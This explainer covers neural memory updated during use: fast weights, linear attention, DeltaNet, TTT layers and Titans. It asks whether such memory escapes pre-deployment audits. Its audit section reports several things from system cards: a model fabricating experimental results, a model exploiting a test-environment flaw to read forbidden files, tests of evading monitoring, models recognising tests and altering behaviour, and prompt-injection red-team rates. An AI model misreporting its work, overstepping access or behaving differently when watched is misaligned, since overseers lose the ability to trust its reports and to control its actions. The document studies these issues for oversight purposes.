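# Neural memory that is updated at test time, and whether it counts as memory or as weights

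## Weights, working state and what a pre-deployment audit examines

Neural memory updated at test time is storage inside a language model whose contents change while people use the model. In most language models, the programs behind chatbots, the numbers that training produced (the weights) stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A few designs let some of the numbers change. Titans trains a small network on each text as it comes in, and MemoryLLM keeps a pool of vectors (lists of numbers) and overwrites part of it with every new passage. These designs are attractive because the ordinary way of keeping a long text available takes more computer memory with every word. This kind of memory is used as temporary storage, but it is built much like the trained network itself. Developers examine the trained network before release, when the contents that the memory will pick up during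 use don't yet exist.

### One sentence passing through a model

To continue the sentence "Ines sails and Tom cooks, so dinner is up to", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model and one of six that Qasim, Zhang and colleagues examined in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), each vector has 2,560 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma's case, and each layer adjusts every vector. Vectors in the stack are called hidden vectors because they never appear in the output.

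Each layer starts with attention, which moves information between tokens. From a token's hidden vector the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The key serves as an address, the value as the content filed there, and the query as the address to look up. At the last token, "to", the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token j so far:

score_j = (q · k_j) / √d

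Here d is the length of the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares α_j that add up to 1. Attention outputs the weighted sum Σ α_j v_j, which the layer adds to the hidden vector of "to". If the shares for "Tom" and "cooks" are large, this vector at the end of the sentence now contains the information that Tom is the cook, and the model can use it to predict the next token. Real models run many such lookups, called heads, in parallel, and few heads have roles this distinct. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer begins. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "to" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Tom" should be among the most probable.

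The numbers that turn a hidden vector into a query, a key or a value, and those inside the feed-forward network, are the model's parameters, or weights. They start out random. Training runs the model on real text and measures its loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Calculus then supplies the gradient ∇L, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

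θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for all the parameters and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this over an enormous body of text. Some of the memories at issue here run the same kind of step while the model is in use.

The model uses two facts to predict "Tom". The first, that cooks make dinner, is stored in its weights from training on many other texts. The second, that Tom is the cook, appears only in this sentence, and the model holds it only in hidden vectors and the keys and values computed from them.

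### What the model keeps while it reads

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the layers. Attention at the newest position uses only the newest query, but it needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). The software stores these in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again at each step. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the process into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it processes one new token per step and adds that token's keys and values to the cache.

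*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates the size of the key-value cache for Meta's Llama-3-70B. For each token, the cache stores one key and one value in each of 8 key-value heads in each of 80 layers. Each key or value has 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, so the total is about 328 kilobytes per token. An input of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, therefore takes about 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip.

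The model can recompute everything in the cache. Qasim and colleagues removed the cache, recomputed the keys and values from the hidden vectors and the frozen weights, and got exactly the same 30 tokens of output in all six models. The models were small (135 million to 4 billion parameters) and the test was short, but the result follows from the architecture, so size should not matter. In layers that attend only to a recent window of text, rebuilding a key also requires the token's position within the window. The hidden vectors that enter the first layer are the tokens' entries in a lookup table, so anyone with the transcript and the weights can rebuild the cache.

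This is where people usually draw the line. Weights are learned once and serve every user. Working state, meaning the hidden vectors and the cache, comes from one input, and the software discards it afterwards. Four properties normally travel together on each side:

| | Weights | Working state |
|---|---|---|
| How the numbers are written | Gradient descent over a training corpus | Ordinary computation on one input |
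| How long they last | Until the developer releases a new version | Until the request or conversation ends |
| Who shares them | Every user | One user |
| When anyone examines them | Before release, version by version | Only for the inputs that testers try |

The properties in the four rows need not occur together. Fast weights, the memory parameters that the input rewrites during use, may change by gradient descent like ordinary weights but disappear when the input ends. A pool of hidden vectors can be written by ordinary computation, like a cache, but outlast the text that produced it. Both count as weights by some rows and as working state by others.

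### Opacity

A developer can print out every weight in a model, but nobody can point to the number that holds "cooks make dinner", because training spread that regularity over many parameters, each of which also contributes to much else. A store of information is opaque to the extent that a person with full access to it cannot tell, without further experiment, what it holds or what effect it will have. Opacity is therefore different from secrecy, and publishing a model's weights does not reduce it.

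Text notes are among the more readable forms of memory. If a model saves "Tom is the cook" to a file, a person can read, correct or delete the note, though it may be false or incomplete. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, after tests that pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to evade monitoring, OpenAI called for auditing methods that do not depend solely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer. OpenAI called for these methods even though it had found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text.

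A key-value cache is easier to interpret than weights but harder than plain text. Its numbers are unreadable on their own, but each key and value belongs to one token at one layer, and the source text is usually saved. The token is only a rough guide to what an entry contains, since in the upper layers the entry for "cooks" also carries some information from the words before it. Weights can't be matched to tokens this way, because every batch of training text adjusted them and no single passage accounts for any one weight.

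### What a pre-deployment audit covers

A pre-deployment audit is the testing and inspection of a fixed model version by its developer and invited testers before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes evaluation before deployment as the dominant approach in machine learning and sorts auditors by access. A developer's own teams typically have white-box access, which includes the model's internals and training pipeline. Outside researchers usually have black-box access, which lets them try inputs and look at outputs. Trusted third parties have a level of access between the two.

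Large developers publish the results in a system card, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as a technical report on how an AI system is developed, evaluated and deployed. A good example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1 and more than 200 pages long. Both models have the same weights. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is available to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. Training produces many intermediate snapshots, but the card's results come from the final ones unless otherwise noted.

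Other models do much of the behavioural testing. An investigator model probes the new model in about 4,100 sessions, starting from a list of about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. It can invent users, fake tool results, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or bypassing a required human approval. Anthropic lists seven blind spots in this procedure, including very long sessions, languages other than English, and settings where several models work together.

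Red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose, includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The security firm Gray Swan ran a fixed set of attacks gathered from public competitions, and an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. A stronger automated attacker, which had trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 57% of attempts when Anthropic switched off its extra defences. All of those successes came on requests that Anthropic's safety filters had diverted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of the total. The attacker never succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A test result can therefore already reflect a whole system of filters and fallback models, with the named model's weights as one component.

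For the interpretability check, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that takes the hidden vector at a given token and describes it in English. In one coding session, the model had no way to run code but reported that its second version of a game opponent had won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions at those tokens indicated that the model was inventing the experiment. This is an advance on reading the output alone, but Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and took all the hidden vectors from an early snapshot of the model rather than the released version. The descriptions also cover only the model's working state, not its weights.

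Since the results apply to one set of weights, a new set needs new results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks later and covered the same main areas of testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9, again with one underlying model under two names and again with a system card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through that card section by section. He lists among its contents testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and a new evaluation of goal-guarding, which concerns whether a model tries to protect its goals from further training. Because the weights stay fixed, a developer can also run improved tests on the same model later. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the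 same model's results on the new versions.

### Audited weights are still only partly understood

None of this establishes what is in the weights. The September card records that outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's test environment to read files it should not have reached. This happened once in thousands of trials, and when the partner checked its records, it found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic also concedes that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of test sessions, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, adds that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

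Anthropic now reports a figure for the second of these gaps, though it is hard to interpret. White-box readouts indicated in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card offers almost no estimate of the size or even the direction of the resulting change in behaviour. The objection seems fair, because if a model acts differently when it detects a test, the audit measures the wrong behaviour, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the card does not make clear what biology score would have crossed the next danger threshold. An audit of weights thus yields a large body of evidence and a judgement about risk, but not a reading of what the weights contain.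 Any comparison with self-updating memory should start from that modest standard.

### Two separate claims

The worry about memory that is updated during use combines two claims. The first is that such a memory is at least as hard to read as trained weights. The second is that a pre-deployment audit misses the memory's contents because they are written after release. Either claim can be true without the other. Developers audit trained weights despite their opacity, and a pre-deployment audit misses any plain text notes that a model later writes during use, however easy they are to read.

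## Fast weights: a memory whose parameters the input rewrites

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection of a small neural network two weights and used their sum. The slow weight changed gradually and held long-term knowledge, while the fast weight changed quickly and kept decaying towards zero, so its value depended only on recent input. They called the fast weights a "temporary overlay" on the slow ones, a description that still fits most later designs.

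Hinton and Plaut trained a network on 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings until its slow weights held all the pairs. They then taught it five new pairs without practising the old ones, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only 10 of the original 100, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as those 10. Each pair is stored across many connections, which makes trained weights hard to interpret and also means that practising some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. If fast weights make this correction, it lasts only until they decay, and then the network can recall the five new pairs again.

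In that network, both weights followed the same gradient and differed only in step size and decay. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) uses two networks instead. A slow network takes the input and computes changes to the weights of a fast network, and training teaches the slow network which changes help later. In current terms, the slow network contains the update rule, which is the learned procedure for changing the memory in response to new input. The fast network's weights at a given moment are the memory state.

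An earlier conference paper, Schmidhuber's *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), describes a test in which a pair of networks had to remember where a simulated driver had parked. The slow network received a brief signal for one of three parking slots, along with random distracting signals. Some time later, an input meaning "where is my car?" switched on in the fast network, which had to identify the slot. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network learned to strengthen the right connection and leave it unchanged until the driver moved. The fast network had just three weights, one per slot, so anyone could read the stored location from them. Fast weights are therefore not inherently opaque, but they become harder to interpret when many items share the same weights.

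### A matrix in place of the cache

Ordinary attention compares each query with every stored key, which is why the key-value cache grows with the text. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention becomes a fast-weight memory once the softmax is gone. The output for a query q is then

Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

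Here v kᵀ is a matrix with one row for each number in the value and one column for each number in the key, and each cell holds the product of the two. The sum in brackets on the right does not involve q, so the model can add it up while reading and throw the individual keys and values away. What remains is one matrix M:

write: M ← M + v kᵀ

read: o = M q

This is called linear attention because its total computation grows linearly with the length of the text, not quadratically. Practical versions first pass the keys and queries through a simple function, and many also rescale the result, but they write to the memory in the same way.

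M takes much less space than the cache for long texts. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, as in Llama-3-70B, M has 16,384 numbers however long the text gets. One head of the cache uses that many for 64 tokens.

A small example shows how stored values can interfere with each other. Suppose each key is two numbers and each value is one number, so that M is a row of two numbers, which starts at (0, 0). Storing the value 3 at key (1, 0) gives M = (3, 0). Storing the value 5 at key (0.6, 0.8) adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so M becomes (6, 4). To read the value at a key, the model multiplies each number in M by the matching number in the key and adds the products. Key (1, 0) returns 6 instead of 3, and key (0.6, 0.8) returns 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8 instead of 5.

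Both answers are wrong because the keys overlap. Their dot product is 0.6, so each read adds 0.6 times the other value, giving 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6 and 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.8. If the keys were at right angles, the values would not mix. But at most d keys of d numbers each can all be at right angles to each other, and Schlag and colleagues conclude that storing more than d items must cause retrieval errors. With 128-number keys, the memory reaches that limit after about a paragraph of text.

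### Writing only the error

Schlag and colleagues replaced plain addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960. The layer first looks up what the memory already returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

M ← M + β (v − M k) kᵀ

The model computes the write strength β, a value between 0 and 1, for each token. Layers that use this rule are called DeltaNet layers.

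The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. The memory's squared error on the new item is

ℓ(M) = ½ ‖M k − v‖²

and its gradient is (M k − v) kᵀ. Moving M against this gradient with step size β gives exactly the formula above. Ordinary training takes the same kind of step, but with a different objective: this one only makes M return a particular value for a particular key.

In the example with β = 1, the first write again gives (3, 0). For the second key, this memory returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the error is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. Adding 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives M = (4.92, 2.56). Key (0.6, 0.8) now returns exactly 5, but the older key (1, 0) returns 4.92 instead of 3.

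The matrix can hold both items, since M = (3, 4) would return 3 and 5, but one pass in this order does not reach it. Had the items come in the opposite order, the delta rule would have reached (3, 4) in one pass. That exact result is a coincidence of these numbers, but the delta rule's result generally depends on order, whereas plain addition gives (6, 4) either way. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. Linear attention in effect takes every gradient at the same starting state, while DeltaNet takes each one at the state left by the previous writes. A delta-rule memory state therefore depends on both what the model read and the order in which it read it. Nobody could tell from (4.92, 2.56) alone whether one item, two or fifty had produced it.

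### Letting old contents fade

Plain addition never removes anything, and the delta rule removes only what lies along the new key. Many layers therefore add a decay gate, a factor α between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole memory before each write. The layer called Mamba-2 combines decay with addition:

M ← α M + v kᵀ

Gated DeltaNet shrinks M in the same way and then applies the delta rule. With α = 0.5 before the second write, the example comes out as follows.

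| Rule | Memory state after both writes | Read at (1, 0), where 3 went in | Read at (0.6, 0.8), where 5 went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |
| Addition with decay | (4.5, 4) | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Delta rule | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |
| Delta rule with decay | (3.96, 3.28) | 3.96 | 5 |

Decay brings the older item closer to 3 here only because the overlap between the keys had pushed it too high. If the keys had been at right angles, decay would have reduced the item from 3 to 1.5.

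*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses separate gates to control how much old content to erase and how much new content to write, instead of a single β for both. In models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, it outperformed Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and two newer layers overall, with the clearest gain on retrieval from long texts.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) note in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that these layers have also been tested at large scale, with Mamba-2 in Nemotron-H and Gated DeltaNet in Kimi Linear. A general worry about fast weights would have to cover models like these too.

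### A small network as the memory

A matrix can only apply a linear map to its keys. In 2024, Sun and colleagues introduced the TTT layer, which replaces the matrix with a small neural network f, usually of two layers, whose weights W are the memory state. TTT stands for test-time training, which means changing parameters by gradient steps while the model processes an input. As Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTTT*, set it out, the layer does four things at each token:

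1. It computes a key k, a value v and a query q from the token's hidden vector, using slow weights.
2. It measures how badly the memory network returns the value for the key: ℓ(W) = ½ ‖f_W(k) − v‖².
3. It takes one gradient step, W ← W − η∇ℓ(W).
4. It outputs f_W(q), computed with the new weights.

Training a memory f to return a token's value when given its key is called key-value binding. If f is a single matrix, each training step is the delta rule. If f has two layers, one write can change both how the network represents keys and what it returns for them. Titans trains its memory this way and adds momentum, among other things.

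The extra layer makes the memory slow to write. Software can rearrange the sums for a matrix memory and process many tokens at once with exactly the same result, but in a network memory the gradient at each token depends on the weights left by all the earlier tokens. To avoid this dependence, most implementations compute every gradient in a block of tokens using the weights from the start of the block, so the later steps use outdated weights. Loo and colleagues instead guess the whole series of gradients and refine the guess. At 4,000 tokens, two rounds of refinement matched the accuracy of the block method and ran 32 times as fast. Their models, with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, predicted text better than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 and recalled more.

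A more expressive memory does not always hold a text better. Li and colleagues trained models of about half a billion parameters and tested them on finding needles, which are strings planted in a long text. A model with a nonlinear memory that took each gradient at its current state found 28% of the needles. A version that took every gradient at the fixed starting state, so that no gradient depended on what had already been written, found 38%. When Li and colleagues fitted memories directly to a fixed set of keys and values, a linear map could reach a lower error than a two-layer network after one pass, and the network's advantage appeared only with further passes. As with the state (3, 4), but on a larger scale, the memory has the capacity, but a single reading of the text does not find the weights that use it. Giving each layer of the memory its own target and its own delta rule raised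 the share of needles found to 50%. A comparable model with full attention (attention over the whole text) found 72%.

Cho, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *MoNe*, got much better recall by attaching a separate memory network to each layer of a frozen half-billion-parameter Qwen model, which added 6.4% to its size. The memory networks read the text in segments of 512 tokens. When a question arrives, they turn the question into extra keys and values, which the frozen attention layers use in place of the text. At 128,000 tokens, this system found a single needle 96% of the time and the right one among several 94% of the time. A conventional search system that pasted relevant passages into the prompt scored 89% and 71%. The Qwen model with the whole text in its prompt scored 28% and 0%, but the comparison is unfair because that model can handle only 32,000 tokens. The tasks are synthetic, and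 Cho and colleagues trained the writing procedure on answers to questions about the stored text. Still, fast weights can evidently support precise recall when trained this way.

### The trained start and the temporary change

A memory network has to start somewhere. Loo and colleagues write its weights at token t as a sum:

W_t = W₀ + ΔW_t

W₀ is an ordinary trained parameter, fixed at release. ΔW holds the changes made while processing the current sequence, and it starts at zero for every new one. The decay gate shrinks only ΔW, so forgetting returns the memory to W₀ rather than to an empty state. A pre-deployment audit can therefore cover W₀ and the update rule, but it can cover ΔW only for the texts that testers try.

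Li and colleagues compared a DeltaNet model whose memory started at zero with one whose memory started at a learned W₀. The learned start raised needle retrieval from 25% to 41%, so a good part of what looks like memory performance can come from slow weights.

Training such a model takes two nested loops. The inner loop updates the memory on the current text. The outer loop is ordinary training of the slow weights, which include W₀, the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the numbers that set step sizes and decay. For each training text, the outer loop sets the memory to W₀ and runs the inner loop from the first token to the last, just as it would run in use. It then averages the next-token losses, computes the gradient of that average with respect to the slow weights by backpropagating through all the inner updates, and takes a gradient step. Because each inner update contains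 a gradient, this calculation involves gradients of gradients.

The two-item example shows how this can affect the write strength. If the second write has strength β, the memory then returns 3 + 1.92β at the first key and 1.8 + 3.2β at the second. If the training texts require both items equally often, the total squared error is smallest at β ≈ 0.74, where the reads are about 4.41 and 4.15, and the outer loop will push β towards that value. If the texts almost always require the latest item, β will move towards 1. The outer loop can also change the matrix that produces keys, so that items the model must keep separate get keys closer to right angles. After training, what the outer loop has learned stays fixed. Cho and colleagues describe their update as "a fixed, pre-learned algorithm at deployment".

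Tandon and colleagues found that gradient steps make a useful memory only if an outer loop has prepared the starting weights for them. They removed attention from a small Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, so that it could carry information from earlier tokens only by changing its weights, and then let it take a gradient step on each token it read. These steps barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When the weights came from an outer loop that ran through the same steps, the model did almost as well as one with full attention, at least over the 128 tokens of the test.

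### Writing into the model's own layers

All the memories so far are additions to the model. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, rewrite a part that every Transformer already has, the feed-forward network in each layer. In current models this network contains three matrices. Two of them, W_gate and W_up, expand the hidden vector into a longer vector z. The third, W_down, turns z back into a vector of the original size:

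o = W_down z

In-Place TTT freezes the first two matrices and rewrites W_down in selected layers. *Select-TTT* (2026), a follow-up, keeps the same division.

W_down also holds part of what the model learned in training. As one reason to write there, Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that treats feed-forward networks as stores of general knowledge. The two facts behind "dinner is up to Tom", one from training and one from the sentence, could then be in the same matrix. That matrix is still the sum W₀ + ΔW, but W₀ is now a working part of the audited model.

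The model reads in chunks of, say, 1,024 tokens. It processes each chunk with the current W_down and only then writes:

W_down ← W_down + η Σ_t v̂_t z_tᵀ

This is the additive write of linear attention, with z_t as the key and a new kind of value, v̂_t. In a standard TTT layer, both key and value come from the same token. Suppose a text contains "Tom cooks" and later mentions Tom again. The standard target stores something about "Tom" under "Tom", which helps little in predicting the next word. Feng and colleagues build v̂_t from a learned mixture of nearby token vectors, including those of later tokens, so the memory can store "cooks" under "Tom". They prove that a next-token target raises the score of the right continuation and leaves the scores of other words almost unchanged, while the standard target barely raises the right continuation's score. The proof assumes that the vectors of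 different tokens are nearly at right angles and that a word produces a similar z each time it appears. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, make a similar change to matrix memories by storing each value under the key of the token before it.

Because the architecture stays the same, developers can add this memory to a finished model with some further training. Feng and colleagues did so with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of 4 billion parameters. They gave it about 35 billion more tokens, at lengths of up to 128,000, and trained a copy without the memory on the same data. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests of long-text use, the memory changed the score as follows:

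| Length of text (tokens) | Without memory | With In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 32,000 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The advantage peaks at 64,000 tokens, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length. At that peak, the gain was 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

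These models kept full attention, so the cache could still supply exact details, and the scores measure what the memory adds to it. Feng and colleagues also trained 4-billion-parameter models from scratch on texts of 8,000 tokens. With full attention, the memory raised the RULER score at 16,000 tokens from 6.6 to 20.0. When attention covered only a recent window of text, the memory raised the score at that length from 5.1 to 7.6, so it made up for very little of the text outside the window.

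A later result casts doubt on the gains. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) compared In-Place TTT with their own method, using the same data, compute, chunk size and choice of layers, and found that In-Place TTT did not improve on the released models. Both findings may be correct, because the baselines differ. Feng and colleagues used a model that had received the same extra training, while Ouyang and colleagues used the released models. If the extra training lowers performance somewhat, In-Place TTT can outperform the first baseline but not the second.

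Ouyang and colleagues blame what gets written to the weights. Their version stores the hidden vector the same layer produces at the next token, which already reflects the text up to that point. On texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, it improved RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The update procedure in use is also different. The model reads the whole prompt, calculates a single change to W_down from at most the last 8,192 tokens, answers, and then restores the old weights.

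### Learning from the final prediction

In every design described so far, each layer has its own local objective. The gradient that rewrites a layer's memory stays inside that layer, so each write takes little compute. But a layer can get better at its local task without improving the model's predictions. The obvious alternative is to use the next-token loss that trained the model. Ouyang and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much compute to send the gradient back from the output through all the layers in between.

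Tandon and colleagues paid that price. Their method, TTT-E2E (for "end-to-end"), starts from a Transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every batch of b = 1,000 tokens or so, the model takes one step on its own prediction errors:

W ← W − η (1/b) Σ_t ∇L_t(W)

L_t is the loss on token t. The objective doesn't use keys or values. The step changes only feed-forward networks, because updating attention made training unstable, and only those in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in training. When generating text, the model takes the same steps on its own output, one for each full batch.

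The change of objective had a measurable effect by itself. In models of 760 million parameters, a window-only Transformer had a loss of 2.827. Adding a memory with key-value binding lowered the loss to 2.818, simplifying how the model reads that memory left it at 2.819, and switching the objective to the final prediction loss lowered it to 2.806. The differences look small because the texts were only 8,000 tokens long, so the window covered each one in full.

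The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens and then adapted to books of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, the window-only model predicted worst of all the methods. With TTT-E2E added, it predicted better than full attention. This advantage stayed the same as the texts got longer, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. TTT-E2E also processed a prompt of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Its weakness is slow training. Each step took 3.4 times as long as with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers do most training.

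Some of TTT-E2E's advantage does not come from memory, since it already predicted better in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only have to suit the text at hand, because later updates will adapt them to what comes next, whereas fixed weights must suit everything. This benefit comes from the outer loop and appears in the slow weights. The updates clearly matter too, because the window-only model did badly on long texts.

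For exact recall, the table gives the share of needles found in the easiest of three retrieval tests, next to the share of the text that fits in the attention window.

| Length of text (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text inside the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Window only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
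| TTT-E2E | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

TTT-E2E found the needle about as often as the needle was inside the window, so its memory improved prediction but not recall. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant, such as the deliberately irrelevant string used as the needle.

In the same test at 128,000 tokens, the model with key-value binding, which uses a local loss, also found only 1% of the needles, so the choice of a final loss over a local one does not explain the failure. Training probably matters more. Tandon and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet found 26% of these easy needles at 32,000 tokens, while Li and colleagues' much smaller one found 99% at the same length, with a window of only 512 tokens. When the needle was a long random identifier, the smaller model's score dropped to 1%. A score on one needle test is therefore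 weak evidence of what a fast-weight memory holds in general.

Someone inspecting a memory updated by key-value binding can start from the objective, which specifies the value the memory should return for each key, although trained layers may not work as stores of that kind. TTT-E2E provides no such pairs to check, because its only objective is better prediction. Each step spreads the influence of about 1,000 tokens over all the rewritten weights, which number 88 million in the 760-million-parameter model.

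## Titans: a memory network that writes according to surprise

In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) start from the memory of a TTT layer, a small network updated by a gradient step on each token. They add a momentum term, which continues a strong write over the next few tokens, and a gate that makes old contents fade. They call the gradient "surprise", by analogy with people, who remember unexpected events better than routine ones.

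### The update rule

The memory M is a feed-forward network with one or more layers. Its loss on token t, with key k_t and value v_t, is

ℓ(M) = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

The surprise is the gradient ∇ℓ with respect to the memory's own weights. It is large when the memory returns something far from v_t. The update then has two lines:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1})

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

Some letters change meaning here. θ_t is the step size for the current token, η_t is the share of the previous change that carries over, and α_t is the share of the memory that the gate erases, whereas α in Gated DeltaNet was the share kept. The model computes all three from the token. If M is a single matrix and both η_t and α_t are zero, the update reduces to the delta rule.

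S_t is momentum, which ordinary training also uses to keep parameters moving in the direction of recent steps. Behrouz and colleagues add it because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, and the memory would then miss what follows. The forgetting gate α_t manages the memory's limited capacity. At α_t = 0 the memory keeps everything, and at α_t = 1 it loses everything it held before the current write.

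To read, the model runs the query through the network, y_t = M(q_t), and changes no weights.

Surprise in this sense depends on the memory, not on the model's next-word prediction. When a rare name appears for the second time, its gradient may be small because the memory already returns the right value, even if the model as a whole failed to predict the name. Surprise is also a matter of degree. The equations contain no threshold, so every token with any error causes a write, and no write is permanent as long as α_t is above zero. If α_t stayed at 0.01, about 37% of a write would remain after 100 tokens. The Google blog post *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) simplifies this with the example of a banana peel in a financial report, which gets priority for "permanent storage", while the model can skip an expected word like "cat".

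### A memory of one number

Suppose the memory is a single number M, the key is always 1 and the value is always 4. The memory returns M, its loss is (M − 4)², and the gradient is 2(M − 4). Let θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with M and S starting at zero.

| Token | Gradient | Carried over from the last change | Added by the new gradient | Memory after the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
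| 2 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.52 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.55 | −0.26 | 4.36 |

By the third token the size of the gradient has fallen from 8 to 0.4, but the write to memory is still 1.1, nearly all of it from momentum. This takes the memory past its target, and the fourth gradient pulls it back. If the same token kept coming, M would settle below its target, at about 3.64, because the gate erases a tenth of the memory each time. The outer loop can learn a smaller α for texts where this shortfall would matter.

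In a real memory, each token has its own key. The momentum term S_{t−1} consists of gradients from earlier tokens, so it keeps writing their keys and values. The current token's key and value enter only through its own gradient. Momentum therefore does not directly help the memory store the tokens that come soon after a surprise, although Behrouz and colleagues present it as a way to do so. This could happen indirectly if the outer loop learned to raise θ_t for tokens that belong with a recent surprise. A large change in the memory at one token may mostly record the tokens before it.

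### What changes during use

Training fixes the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, the functions that produce α_t, η_t and θ_t, and the attention layers. It also fixes a set of vectors that Behrouz and colleagues call persistent memory. These vectors are meant to hold knowledge about the task. The model puts the same ones in front of every input, and they record nothing from use. *Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts the design to reinforcement learning from recorded data, points out that Titans blocks use the persistent vectors in place of a feed-forward network after attention.

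The weights of M and the momentum S change with every token, as do the usual hidden vectors and attention cache. S has one number for each weight in M, so the full memory state is twice the size of the memory network. Resuming from the same point requires copies of both M and S.

Like most network memories, Titans computes its gradients in chunks of tokens. Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) found in *TNT* that a 550-million-parameter Titans model trained with chunks of 64 tokens predicted best when it also ran with chunks of 64. Smaller chunks did not improve its predictions, even though they follow the exact update more closely. The chunk size is therefore in effect part of the update rule, although it is a software setting and is not stored in the weights.

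### Three ways to attach the memory

Titans combines the memory with attention over a limited stretch of text. Attention handles recent tokens exactly, and the memory is meant to supply information from earlier text. Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements.

With memory as context, the model divides the text into segments and does the following for each one:

1. It turns the segment's tokens into queries and reads the memory as the previous segments left it.
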